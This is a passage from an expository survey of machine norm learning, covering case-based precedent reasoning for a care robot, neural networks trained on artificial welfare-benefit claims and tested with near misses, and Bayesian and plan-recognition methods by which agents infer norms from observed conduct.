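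Horty builds on a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond and concludes that the law can do without Hart's core of settled meaning. The court's ranking of the reasons in the moped case settles the scooter's status, whatever "vehicle" means in ordinary speech. Fuller similarly held that the word alone cannot decide even plain cases, but he relied on the rule's purpose, which is harder to write down than a ranking of reasons.

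Suppose a court decides a case for one side on the basis of a reason R. Let U be any set of losing-side factors that were present in the case, and V any set of winning-side factors that includes R. The decision establishes that V outweighs U, written U < V. A collection of decisions is consistent if it never establishes both U < V and V < U. If the collection is consistent, a new decision is permissible only if adding it keeps the collection consistent.

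### What a care robot may keep secret

Suppose a robot looks after patients at home and must decide whether to tell a nurse about missed medicine. The factors in favour of telling are a risk to the patient's health and the fact that the patient lives alone. The factors in favour of silence are that the patient has refused disclosure or has already arranged to see a doctor. Mr Adams has missed his heart tablets and asked the robot to tell nobody. An ethics board decides that the robot should tell the nurse, and gives the health risk as its reason. This decision establishes that the health risk outweighs the refusal, written {refusal} < {health risk}.

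| Patient | For telling | For silence | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams (precedent) | health risk | refusal | tell, because of the health risk |
| Brown | health risk, lives alone | refusal | must tell |
| Clark | health risk | refusal, doctor's appointment | either |

The Adams decision requires the robot to disclose Mrs Brown's secret. That decision ranks a refusal below every set of factors that includes a health risk, and keeping her secret would mean ranking her refusal above the combination of the health risk and her living alone.

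Mr Clark's appointment is a reason that was absent from the Adams case, so the robot may either tell the nurse or keep quiet because of the appointment. Telling the nurse would establish that a health risk outweighs a refusal and an appointment combined, while keeping quiet would establish that the appointment outweighs the health risk. Both rankings are compatible with the Adams decision. The robot still may not keep quiet because of the refusal alone, since that decision already ranked a refusal below a health risk.

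Now suppose the board decides that the robot should keep silent about Clark. The norm the robot learns from this decision depends on the board's reason. If the reason is the appointment alone, the robot must also keep silent about Ms Davis, who is at risk and has an appointment but has never refused disclosure. If the reason is the appointment and the refusal together, the decision does not settle her case.

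*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) sets out a logic by Horty that a machine can use to reason with a ranking and act on it. The logic combines known facts with default rules, such as "if there is a health risk, tell the nurse", and a priority order among the rules. A rule is triggered if its condition follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the other rules that the agent has adopted. In the Adams case, the facts trigger one rule for telling and one for silence, and the robot follows the rule with the higher priority. In the Clark case, neither the rule about health risks nor the one about appointments has priority over the other, so the designer has to decide what the robot does. The cautious choice is to have it ask a person.

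The model also treats each factor as either present or absent. Missing one vitamin pill might count as a health risk, and the Adams precedent would then require the robot to report it over the patient's objection. GenEth would avoid this by giving the vitamin pill a lower score. Users of the factor model have to add another factor, such as "the risk is trivial", before the board can distinguish the two cases.

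### Acquiring norms piecemeal

Ilaria Canavotto, also a philosopher, has worked with Horty and Eric Pacuit on using this model to collect norms for machines. In a 2023 research seminar talk, summarised in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), she described a body of norms whose growth is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". This follows the common law, in which many judges each decide the case in front of them and nobody has to write the whole code. The approach is hybrid because people judge particular cases and an explicit logic determines what follows from their judgments.

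Canavotto illustrates her formal account of how a machine could acquire norms with a proposed application, a robot childminder. Its norms might begin with a parent's decision that a child who feels ill may skip homework, because rest matters more than finishing on time. Later decisions, perhaps by another parent or a teacher, would add to this ranking as occasions arose, so nobody would have to foresee every combination of illness, homework and bedtime. When she presented the work again in November 2023, in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023), the programme still included open questions and work in progress.

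In a related project, AXAIS, Horty works with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. According to the Vienna Science and Technology Fund, they aim to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. They also hope to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as lawyers reason from cases.

Because the norms grow one decision at a time, the order of the cases matters. One board might settle Clark's case in favour of telling and another in favour of silence. Both decisions are permissible, and each would bind the robots that relied on it, so two robots could follow opposite norms on the same facts even though each one's precedents were consistent. The model also includes no test of whether a precedent was right, so if the board misjudged Adams, the robot must repeat the mistake with Brown.

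### Contradiction, overruling and change

Separate decision-makers will sometimes contradict each other. Suppose a second board, unaware of the first board's decision, contradicts it by deciding that a refusal outweighs a health risk. No later decision can make the collection consistent again, so a strict ban on inconsistency would forbid every later decision. A weaker rule forbids only decisions that add a new contradiction. The rest of the ranking then stays usable, but the robot has no guidance on patients like Adams, and a person still has to choose between the boards.

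To choose well, that person needs information that the factors do not include. According to Araszkiewicz, when someone cites an earlier case, lawyers ask whether a higher court decided it, whether the decision is final, and whether it is so old that it is obsolete or too recent to be well established. They also look for another case that has more in common with the present one but doesn't support the same conclusion. A machine can take such points into account only if its records include each decision's court, date and status.

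Courts with enough authority can also overrule a precedent. In the factor model, this means deleting the old decision and the rankings that depend on it. But deleting the Adams decision may change nothing if the robot's records include a decision to tell the nurse about Brown because of the health risk, since that decision also ranks a health risk above a refusal. Whoever overrules Adams therefore has to find every later case that followed it.

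Distinguishing a case is less disruptive than overruling it. The board that kept Clark's secret left the Adams decision in place and made an exception for patients with an appointment. Enough exceptions can gradually weaken a norm without contradicting any precedent. Distinguishing therefore handles norm drift when new circumstances prompt the change. But if the community has only changed its mind about patients like Adams, the board has no new factor to cite, and the ban on contradiction preserves the old norm until somebody overrules the Adams decision. GenEth's users had similar difficulty telling a change of mind from a missing duty.

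An archive of ethics opinions can become outdated without any single case being overruled. NSPE warns that its engineering ethics board's opinions from before 1980 are kept only for historical purposes and may no longer be valid, because the code and the law have changed. An old opinion may still interpret an unchanged provision correctly. A system that learned from the whole archive would need a record of which provisions had changed, because an opinion's date is only a rough guide to that.

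### Who names the factors

The ranking can only compare factors that somebody has named, so a missing factor can make an open question look settled. If nobody had listed the doctor's appointment, the robot would have recorded Clark's case as identical to Adams's, and under the model it would have had to tell the nurse. It can also be unclear whether a named factor is present. A patient who mutters "don't make a fuss" may or may not have refused disclosure, and the robot or its user has to decide before the precedent can apply. People did part of this work for Truth-Teller by preparing its cases by hand, using a hierarchy of about 80 relationships between the people involved.

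Araszkiewicz argues that factors are of limited use in civil-law systems, where courts usually settle the facts first and then interpret the words of a statute. In 2011, for instance, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court had to decide what "incurring the cost" meant in a rule on tax exemptions. The tax authority said a company must have actually incurred the cost, while the company argued that documenting it and recording it in the books was enough. The court agreed with the company, mainly to keep the rule in line with accounting law. The decision was surprising because textbooks recommend a strict literal reading of tax exemptions.

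A list of facts about the company would miss most of this reasoning. Araszkiewicz's "case frame" records the interpretation that won, those that lost, the type of argument for each, and why the court preferred the winner. It also records whether the court gave criteria for a term or only named something that falls under it. Criteria give later courts a strong argument for applying them again. If the court only named an instance, later courts still have to work out why it counts. Someone who knew only that the librarian had turned away Ana's coffee would have the same problem.

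Heydari and Leowald expect the doubtful area around a term to shrink as precedents accumulate, which is true as long as the list of factors stays the same. But new devices and treatments keep adding factors, and each new factor doubles the number of combinations. They build their system on rules instead of reasons because they expect rules to be better suited to training language models.

### How far one decision reaches

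A single precedent can settle several cases that nobody has judged. Suppose the care robot has three possible factors for telling and three for silence. There are 49 combinations with at least one factor on each side. The Adams decision settles the four in which there is a health risk and the refusal is the only factor for silence.

The number depends heavily on which case the board decides and what reason it gives. If all three factors for silence had been present and the board had still told the nurse because of the health risk alone, its decision would have settled 28 of the 49. If it had relied on all three factors for telling, it would have settled only seven. A board that wants to teach a robot quickly should therefore look for cases with strong opposing factors and give the shortest reason it is willing to stand by. A mistake in such a case spreads just as widely, so the board should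 also be careful.

A neural network trained on decided benefit claims has to estimate from many examples which features matter and in which direction. The factor model needs fewer decisions because people have already specified the relevant features and their direction, along with the reason for each verdict. Explanation-based learning needs only one precedent because someone has already written the domain theory. Both methods therefore require more work from the people who describe the cases.

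## Neural networks trained on decided benefit claims

A neural network consists of simple units in layers, joined by numerical weights. In supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts these weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the recorded verdicts. In principle, nobody has to name the factors or analyse the vague terms first. *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) tested this idea on claims for a welfare benefit. The networks classified about 99% of new claims correctly, but most of them ignored two of the six conditions for receiving the benefit.

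### Six conditions and 2,400 claims

The benefit was Bench-Capon's own invention, so he knew the correct rationale and could compare it with what the networks had learned. It helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. A claimant must meet all six conditions:

1. be of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man)
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
3. be the patient's spouse
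4. not be absent from the UK
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital
6. live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient

The sixth condition would be a strange policy, but it tests whether a network can learn that the same distance counts for one claimant and against another.

A program generated 2,400 claims with the correct verdicts. Half met every condition. The other 1,200 were split into six groups of 200, each built to fail a different condition, with the remaining details chosen at random. Every claim also included 52 irrelevant numbers. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). On 2,000 new claims, the networks scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%, respectively.

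Bench-Capon then made up claims that met five of the conditions and varied only the claimant's age and sex. The output should have changed from refusal to payment at 60 for women and 65 for men. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved payment at almost any age, even for children. The third network, the least accurate of the three, did use age but set the thresholds far too low, and 15 years apart for men and women instead of five. When he varied the distance and the type of patient, all three networks approved every claim.

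### Why near misses teach more

The networks could ignore two conditions because refused claims usually failed several at once. For example, a network that ignores age will still refuse a claim from a 30-year-old who isn't married to the patient.

Bench-Capon calculated how well a network could score by checking only four of the conditions. Suppose that randomly chosen details satisfy any given condition half the time. The network catches the 800 claims built to fail those four. Checking each of the four conditions also catches half of whatever is left of the other 400, which leaves 200, then 100, 50 and 25. The network therefore gets 25 of 2,400 claims wrong and scores 98.95%, almost exactly what the real networks achieved.

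The three networks scored between 72% and 77% on a test in which every refused claim failed only one condition. A network that had learned four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would have scored 83%, so these networks had probably learned some of those four badly as well.

A benefit with two conditions makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that a claimant must be the patient's spouse and have capital under the limit, and that a learner sees these claims in order:

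| Claim | Spouse? | Capital under limit? | Verdict | Rules that fit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes; no | yes; no | granted; refused | spouse only, capital only, either, both |
| 3 | yes | no | refused | capital only, both |
| 4 | no | yes | refused | both |

Claim 2 fails both conditions, so more claims like it would help no more than the extra petrol cars did in the park example. Claims 3 and 4 are near misses: each fails only one condition, and each halves the number of possible rules. Near misses are also more informative about forbidden conduct in general. If a court convicts a driver who was drunk, speeding and driving without lights, the conviction doesn't show which of these was illegal, but convicting a driver who did nothing else wrong shows that driving without lights is illegal.

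Bench-Capon retrained the networks on 1,200 valid claims and 1,200 near misses. The one with three hidden layers never learned the task properly. The other two scored about 98% on new near misses. Their age thresholds for men and women were now correctly five years apart, although they were set at 45 and 50, and their distance cutoff was about 40 miles instead of 50. The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on the ordinary test, the same as before retraining, so that score alone could not show that the network now decided claims on better grounds.

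### Testing one condition at a time

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 claims. They also turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method. Once a system is accurate enough, an expert writes test cases that satisfy every condition except the one in question, and the system can pass only if it has learned that condition. These are the average scores of networks with one hidden layer, in per cent:

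| Training claims | Ordinary test | Near-miss test | Only age and sex vary | Only distance and patient type vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 near-miss | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 near-miss | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

A network could score about 50% on either of the last two tests by guessing. Networks learned both conditions far better from the 2,400 near-miss claims than from 50,000 ordinary ones, because ordinary data contains hardly any near misses. If each detail is equally likely to take any value in the ranges that Steging and colleagues used, only about nine of the 1,200 refused claims in the smaller ordinary set fail exactly one condition, and only one or two of those fail on age. The larger set contains about 30 that fail only on age, which explains why more data helped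 only a little.

The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant numbers, networks with two or three hidden layers scored at least 98% on every test, even after training on ordinary claims. In that version, over 40% of the refused ordinary claims fail only one condition.

SHAP, a widely used technique that estimates how much each input contributes to an output, offers a way to examine a network without writing special tests. Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied it to two networks in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*. For a network trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, SHAP exposed the fault by showing that sex and patient type had almost no influence. For one trained on 50,000, it gave distance and patient type high scores, although that network was right only 64% of the time on claims that depended only on those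 two features. The scores showed that the network used both features, but not that it combined them wrongly.

### A real rule with exceptions

Steging and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two articles of the Dutch Civil Code, which *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* sets out in full. A person who commits an unlawful act must repair the damage if the act can be imputed to them. It can be imputed if it was their fault, or if the law or common opinion makes them answerable for its cause. There are exceptions for justified acts and for damage that the broken norm was not meant to prevent. The researchers reduced the articles to ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases. The person must repair the damage in 112 of them.

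Networks trained on all the possible cases learned the rule perfectly or almost perfectly. Steging and colleagues report that networks trained on 500 examples, which covered about a third of the possible cases, scored 98 to 99% on an ordinary test. They scored 91 to 94% on 128 cases in which only imputability varied. This is only slightly better than always answering "pay", which would score 87.5% because the person must pay in 112 of those cases.

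The network with three hidden layers made no mistakes on the 112 cases, so its accuracy of 91.5% means it wrongly ordered payment in about 11 of the other 16. Steging and colleagues report an error rate of 87.5% on those 16, which is too high to fit their accuracy figure. Near misses were again scarce in the training data. On average, only about four of the 250 training cases without a duty to pay lacked only imputability.

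In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij moved closer to real court records. They generated cases from legal experts' model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. The model has 32 factors grouped under five issues, and a case counts as a violation only if all five are met. They scored networks on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is no better than guessing. Training on near misses raised the scores on the two hardest issues from 93.1 to 98.3 and from 94.9 to 99.1. The advantage was largest with few training cases.

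They also reversed some of the facts at random to imitate inconsistent records. Near-miss training generally kept its advantage on the five issues until they had reversed about 40% of the facts. One source of inconsistency they had in mind was norm drift, in which a court might now reject a complaint it would have upheld 20 years ago. But random errors are a poor imitation of norm drift, which shifts verdicts in one direction and leaves the recent ones consistent. A network trained on both periods without dates cannot distinguish current verdicts from outdated ones.

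### Explicit reasons instead of weights

Other researchers have used the benefit data with programs that learn readable rules. According to *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, one such program produced an accurate set of rules that left out the contributions condition. A reader could notice the omission only if they knew that contributions were supposed to matter.

When Martin Možina and colleagues' rule learner got a claim wrong, an expert explained the correct verdict, and the program had to take the explanation into account. After six explanations, its rules were correct except for a slightly inaccurate distance threshold. Those explanations achieved about as much as thousands of well-chosen verdicts. The method also worked well when the researchers made some of the training verdicts wrong, which is useful because officials often make mistakes in real benefit decisions.

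ARIA, the learning algorithm in Alcaraz's thesis, searches for reasons without such an expert. It builds a graph of arguments from labelled decisions. Each argument is an attribute with a value, such as "capital: high", and can attack the conclusion or another argument. In one variant, arguments can also support one another. Suppose the conclusion is "pay the benefit". High capital might attack it, and "money held in trust for a child" might attack that objection, which would restore the conclusion. A norm with an exception, which has its own exception, has the same structure. In each case, ARIA uses the arguments that apply to the facts, and a reader can follow them to the verdict.

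Alcaraz compares the accuracy of several variants of ARIA with that of a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. He examines the explanations separately, and the benefit experiments show why that matters, since an accurate set of arguments could still omit a condition. ARIA's arguments also depend on how its user divides the data. In his evaluation, Alcaraz divides each continuous attribute into six intervals. Dividing the benefit's age range of 0 to 100 into six equal intervals would put everyone from 50 to 66 in the same one, so no argument could distinguish a pension age of 60 from one of 65.

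### Which conduct gets a verdict

In all the benefit experiments, a known rule produced the verdicts. Verheij, in a commentary on Bench-Capon's paper, recalls Hunter's 1999 objection that such networks only simulate a rule somebody has already written, and so have little to do with law. Verheij thinks Hunter missed the importance of the result, but agrees that the networks cannot take in a landmark precedent or respond to new circumstances. The artificial data does have one advantage, since nobody could have detected the missing conditions without knowing the rule.

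Real verdicts may contain more near misses than Bench-Capon's first data set did. He suggested that people with no chance of getting a benefit rarely claim it, so most refused claimants would fail only one or two conditions, often narrowly. This assumes that claimants understand the conditions. George Priest and Benjamin Klein similarly argued in 1984 that litigants usually settle if they agree on who would win, so the disputes that reach judgment tend to be close. Court records therefore contain relatively few plain cases, as Schauer also pointed out, but they may show a learner where the boundary of a rule lies.

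Selection by detection is more harmful. Suppose that officials check the savings of claimants who live far from the hospital but trust those who live nearby. They then record claims from nearby people with hidden savings as valid, and a network trained on these records learns that savings don't matter for people who live nearby. Undetected violations of any norm can become positive examples in this way, and collecting more records from the same officials would repeat the error.

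A decision can also prevent anyone from learning the right label. If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, point out that a model trained on all the records without allowing for this will learn to copy past detention decisions. Leaving out the detained defendants doesn't solve the problem, because judges did not choose them at random. Disputes that settle before judgment raise the same problem.

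Steging and Zbiegień studied the problem in real fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Chambers of seven judges decide most cases, and a Grand Chamber of 17 judges hears a few of them and makes the final decision. Among the cases from before 2015, Chambers found a violation in 87% and the Grand Chamber in 63%, so the cases that reached the Grand Chamber were a very different sample.

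The researchers trained a language model on the facts of each case to predict the Grand Chamber's verdicts. On the same scale from −100 to 100, it scored −5 when they treated Chamber verdicts as correct and 19 when they used only Grand Chamber cases. On Chamber cases, the first approach scored 14 and the second 0. None of the models predicted well, and their ranking is uncertain because the Grand Chamber test had only 34 cases and the results varied a great deal between runs.

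*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) found that the method researchers use to fill in unknown labels can affect a bail model at least as much as the choice of model does. Each method relies on an assumption that nobody can check, for instance that a detained defendant would have behaved like the most similar released defendant.

Even a final verdict may not show whether the conduct was permitted. Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, note that a court may rule for a defendant because the evidence was insufficient, which is no reason to decide the same way in a similar case with better evidence. Yet data sets often record only which side won. A learner that treats these defendants' conduct as permitted will get the norm wrong.

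### The spirit of a norm

Some critics doubt that even a perfect sample would be enough. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that people who follow a norm competently also grasp its spirit, meaning its purpose and unstated limits. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting for a traffic light stopped on the sloping part of the kerb and blocked a wheelchair user trying to get off the road. A shopper who takes 12 enormous crates to the "12 items or less" till follows the sign's wording but annoys everyone in the queue.

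According to Arnold and Scheutz, praise and blame do not convey why a norm applied in one case and not in another. They add that the situations in which a norm applies may have no observable feature in common. For example, people ask for directions in car parks, in hotel lobbies and by phone, and in each case one person wants to know something that another may be able to tell them. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a learner would need 100 examples, 1,000 or more to capture a request such as "show her some respect".

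The first benefit experiment supports them, since networks got 99% of verdicts right without learning the reasons. The later experiments count against the stronger claim that verdicts cannot convey reasons at all. Networks trained on 50,000 well-chosen claims learned both of the difficult conditions almost perfectly from only the facts and verdicts. The number of examples a learner needs therefore depends heavily on which examples it gets. However, the researchers could produce those claims only because they already knew the conditions, and they used that knowledge to choose the cases.

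The networks also had a column for every fact that mattered. Suppose a hospital closes and a patient has to move to one 55 miles from his wife. Refusing her claim would arguably defeat the purpose of the benefit. But if the records have no column for closures, her claim looks the same as one that officials were right to refuse, and no set of near misses could teach a network the exception. If officials began to record closures and grant such claims, a network could learn the exception like any other condition. Arnold and Scheutz's objection is therefore strongest where a norm depends on circumstances that nobody thought to record.

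They propose that a robot should learn in four steps: recognise which situation it is in, learn explicit norms for that situation, decide which norms to follow when they conflict, and only then learn which permitted actions best achieve its goals. In 2023 they considered only the last step solved. ARIA contributes to the second step because it turns decisions into explicit reasons and exceptions. But it starts from a fixed list of attributes, so it could not find the exception for closed hospitals either.

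## A newcomer inferring norms from observed conduct and sanctions

Ethicists, boards and officials have supplied most of the verdicts so far, but a newcomer to a community usually has none to learn from. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) describes a visitor to a park in Second Life, an online virtual world, who has finished a drink. She doesn't know whether she may drop the cup for a cleaning robot to collect or has to find a bin, and other parks may have different norms, but she can watch the other visitors.

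Researchers call this task norm identification or norm mining. They mostly study it in simulations populated by agents, which are programs that pursue their own goals. The simulated communities are crude, but researchers know exactly which norms are in force, so they can check what a newcomer has learned.

### What happened before the shouting

Savarimuthu and colleagues start from sanctions. They assume that a newcomer can recognise one, such as a shout, before knowing which norm lies behind it. The newcomer records what each visitor does and picks out the sequences that end in a sanction. Suppose it has three:

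- enter, eat, drop cup, shout
- enter, sit, drop cup, shout
- enter, drop cup, walk on, shout

The newcomer then uses association rule mining, a technique shops use to find products that customers buy together, to look for events that appear in a large enough share of these sequences. Dropping a cup appears in all three, but so does entering the park. Both become candidate norms, and the newcomer asks another agent whether each one is real.

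Obligations are harder to find because the sanction follows something that did not happen. A waiter who shouts at a departing customer may be objecting to a missing tip. The newcomer first finds what the sanctioned customers have in common, perhaps that they paid and left. It then searches the visits without a sanction for longer sequences that contain the same two events. If most of these sequences are "pay, tip, leave", tipping is probably the missing step.

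A newcomer that uses this approach can also drop a norm that no longer holds. But it needs violations to learn from, so it would learn nothing about littering in a park where nobody litters.

### Routes that nobody takes

In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2013) infer norms from conduct that draws no sanction. Suppose that travellers from Aberdeen to Paris always change planes in Amsterdam, although they could change in London. A newcomer with a library of possible travel plans works out each traveller's goal, generates every other plan that would achieve it, and marks the steps that appear only in those other plans as possibly forbidden. Steps that appear in every observed journey are possibly obligatory.

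The basic version drops the suspected prohibition if a single traveller changes in London, even if that traveller was breaking a rule. A second version counts the journeys for and against each candidate and keeps the candidate if the ratio is above a threshold. It also keeps any prohibition that no journey has contradicted, even without evidence for it.

Neither version accounts for cost. If flights through London are twice as expensive, travellers will avoid them even without a norm against it, and Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that such differences lead a newcomer to infer false norms. A newcomer may also mistake necessity for obligation, for example when every driver crosses a bridge because it is the only one. In an unpublished test on a simulated road network, their newcomer found the real norms when all the drivers complied, but it also inferred many false obligations when it had seen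 only a few journeys.

### One Bayesian update

Sequence mining needs violations, and basic plan recognition needs their absence. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, combine the two kinds of evidence for communities in which people sometimes comply and sometimes don't. Their method compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms, using Bayes' rule in its odds form:

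posterior odds = prior odds × P(observations | norm) / P(observations | no norm)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the norm predicts the observations than its absence does.

Suppose a newcomer wonders whether a park forbids crossing the lawn. Its prior odds are 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.10. It expects 60% of walkers to cross if there is no norm and 10% if there is one. Each walker then changes the odds by a fixed factor:

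| Walker | Chance if forbidden | Chance if not | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round | 0.9 | 0.4 | multiplies them by 2.25 |
| Crosses | 0.1 | 0.6 | divides them by 6 |

The newcomer watches ten walkers, of whom eight go round and two cross. The likelihood ratio is 2.25⁸ / 6², or about 18. Multiplying this by the prior odds gives posterior odds of about 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67 that there is a norm. The two crossings make a norm less likely but don't rule it out, whereas either one would have done so in the basic version of plan recognition.

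Now suppose it rained that morning, and only 10% of walkers cross wet grass whether or not there is a norm. Both hypotheses then predict the walkers' conduct equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a norm stays at 0.10. If the newcomer doesn't know whether the grass is wet or dry and considers both equally likely, the ratio is about 1.9 and the probability rises only to 0.17. Watching more walkers that morning would hardly help, because the ratio can never reach 2, so the newcomer should come back on a dry day.

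Sanctions would also help the newcomer infer the norm. Cranefield and colleagues multiply the odds by a second likelihood ratio, which depends on who gets punished. It allows for unnoticed violations, violations that someone notices but doesn't punish, and punishments unrelated to a norm. In their simulations, a sanction follows about 98% of violations and 1% of other steps. One shout at a person on the lawn would therefore multiply the odds by about 98, and a crossing without a shout would divide them by about 50.

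Real wardens miss many more forbidden crossings. If they shout at only 6% of them, one shout multiplies the odds of a norm by 6, while one silence lowers the odds by only about 5%. Suppose the warden shouts at one of the two people who cross and ignores the other. The probability of a norm then rises from 0.67 to 0.92 on dry grass, and from 0.10 to 0.39 on grass that the newcomer knows is wet.

The method scores norms one at a time because different norms can require the same conduct. If only two paths lead to a fountain, banning the left path has the same effect as requiring the right one. A newcomer can't tell these two norms apart however much it observes, but it doesn't need to if it aims only to behave properly.

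### How well the newcomer behaved

Cranefield and colleagues tested the three approaches on agents moving through a random network of 35 places. Some norms required or forbade visiting a place at some point, while others applied only to the next step or only after a visit to another place. An agent that ignored the norms chose at random from all the routes to its goal, so it sometimes complied by accident.

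The researchers measured conduct instead of checking whether the newcomer had found the exact norms. Precision is the share of the newcomer's own plans that complied with the real norms. Recall is the share of truly compliant plans that the newcomer allowed itself. These are the averages after 20 observations, in per cent, with precision first:

| Chance that an agent disregards the norms | Bayesian | Sequence mining | Plan recognition |
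|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The Bayesian newcomer did fairly well even in the last row because sanctions continued to reveal the norms. Cranefield and colleagues attribute the other methods' failure to inferring too many norms, which rules out every compliant plan. This explanation fits plan recognition, which inferred 25 to 30 norms on average, but not sequence mining, which inferred fewer than the 18 that the Bayesian method kept. Sequence mining probably chose worse norms. The researchers concede that the test expressed its norms in the form that their method uses.

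Even with the best method, about a third of the newcomer's plans violated a norm. In the 1% condition, precision was 63% after a single observation and rose only to 65% after 20, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. With more observations, the newcomer mainly learned which harmless things it could do. A robot in a real park would need much higher precision, and would have to achieve it without wardens who punish nearly every violation.

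### Assuming that everyone else knows the norms

The lawn calculation depended on a guess that 60% of walkers would cross if nothing forbade it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, replace such guesses with planning. Their newcomer works out what another agent would do for its own reward if a given rule were in force. If an agent passes up an apple within easy reach, that is evidence of a rule against taking it. Malle and colleagues knew of no algorithm in 2019 for comparing conduct with preference, which is close to what this method does. The method can also allow for wet grass, but only if the newcomer knows how much other people dislike wet shoes.

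A Markov game is a model in which several agents change a shared environment through their joint actions and each receives its own reward. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add norms to this model. Each agent assigns a probability to every possible norm and incurs a penalty if it violates one it believes in. Each agent also assumes that all the others know the norms for certain and generally comply with them. This assumption is false whenever other newcomers are present, but it means the agent doesn't have to work out what everyone else believes.

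The environment is a grid with orchards and a river, built in Melting Pot, a simulator from Google DeepMind. Eating an apple earns a reward of 1, and each action carries a penalty of 0.01. Apples grow back faster if there are other apples nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian" and has a marked territory, which has no effect unless a norm gives it one.

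The newcomer considers 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. One forbids taking apples from another agent's territory, and another obliges cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. The newcomer initially gives each norm a probability of 5% and follows it once the probability reaches 95%, which requires a likelihood ratio of 361.

### Too many rules

In the main experiment, three experienced agents practised five of these norms while a newcomer watched and acted beside them. The newcomer learned most of the five within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that reinforcement learning needs without a model of the environment. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence against the norm, and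 its average confidence that the norm existed reached only 0.4.

The newcomer also learned many norms that nobody practised. By the end, it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. That share had been 47% a quarter of the way through, so further observation added false norms faster than true ones. When the experienced agents practised only one norm, 6% of the norms the newcomer accepted were real.

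Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give two explanations for why the newcomer inferred rules that did not exist. Agents complied with some of these rules only by accident. For example, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaner kept the river clean and it hardly ever got that dirty. Other rules overlapped with real ones, and the newcomer could not use its belief in one rule to reduce its belief in another.

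The second problem comes from updating the newcomer's belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one in force. The newcomer takes this shortcut because 68 candidate norms can form 2⁶⁸ different sets, far too many to compare. Suppose it sees agents avoid apples on other agents' land. This supports a norm against taking those apples, but also a norm against entering that land at all. A person who became sure of the first norm would see less need for the second, but the newcomer counts the same conduct in full as evidence for both.

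Unnecessary restrictions can prevent a robot from doing useful work. For example, a robot that wrongly believed it must not move near a dirty river could not clean it.

### Passing norms on

The experienced agents' norms benefited the group. Total reward kept rising when the agents practised all five norms. When they practised none, it did not, and orchards quickly dried up. Cleaning the river mattered a good deal, but a ban on picking apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because saving apples for later meant eating fewer now.

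Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated six agents, two for each role, to test whether norms can outlive the agents that practise them. When an agent reached the end of its limited lifespan, a newcomer took over its role. Three agents knew the norms at the start. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn it from all five other agents.

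The group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied to one role, so a newcomer had only one agent to learn it from. The agents in this experiment also followed a random sample of the norms they considered likely, and drew a new sample every ten steps. An agent on its way to clean the river would abandon the trip if the new sample left out that duty. Others then saw less cleaning and became less sure that the duty existed. The forgetting may therefore have more to do with this sampling than with obligations in general.

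The researchers also started three agents with no established norms. By trying out rules and watching one another, the agents came to agree on some. In eight of 13 runs, they adopted a useful rule requiring egalitarians to clean the river. In six runs, they agreed that nobody facing east may move.

### Quiet in the library

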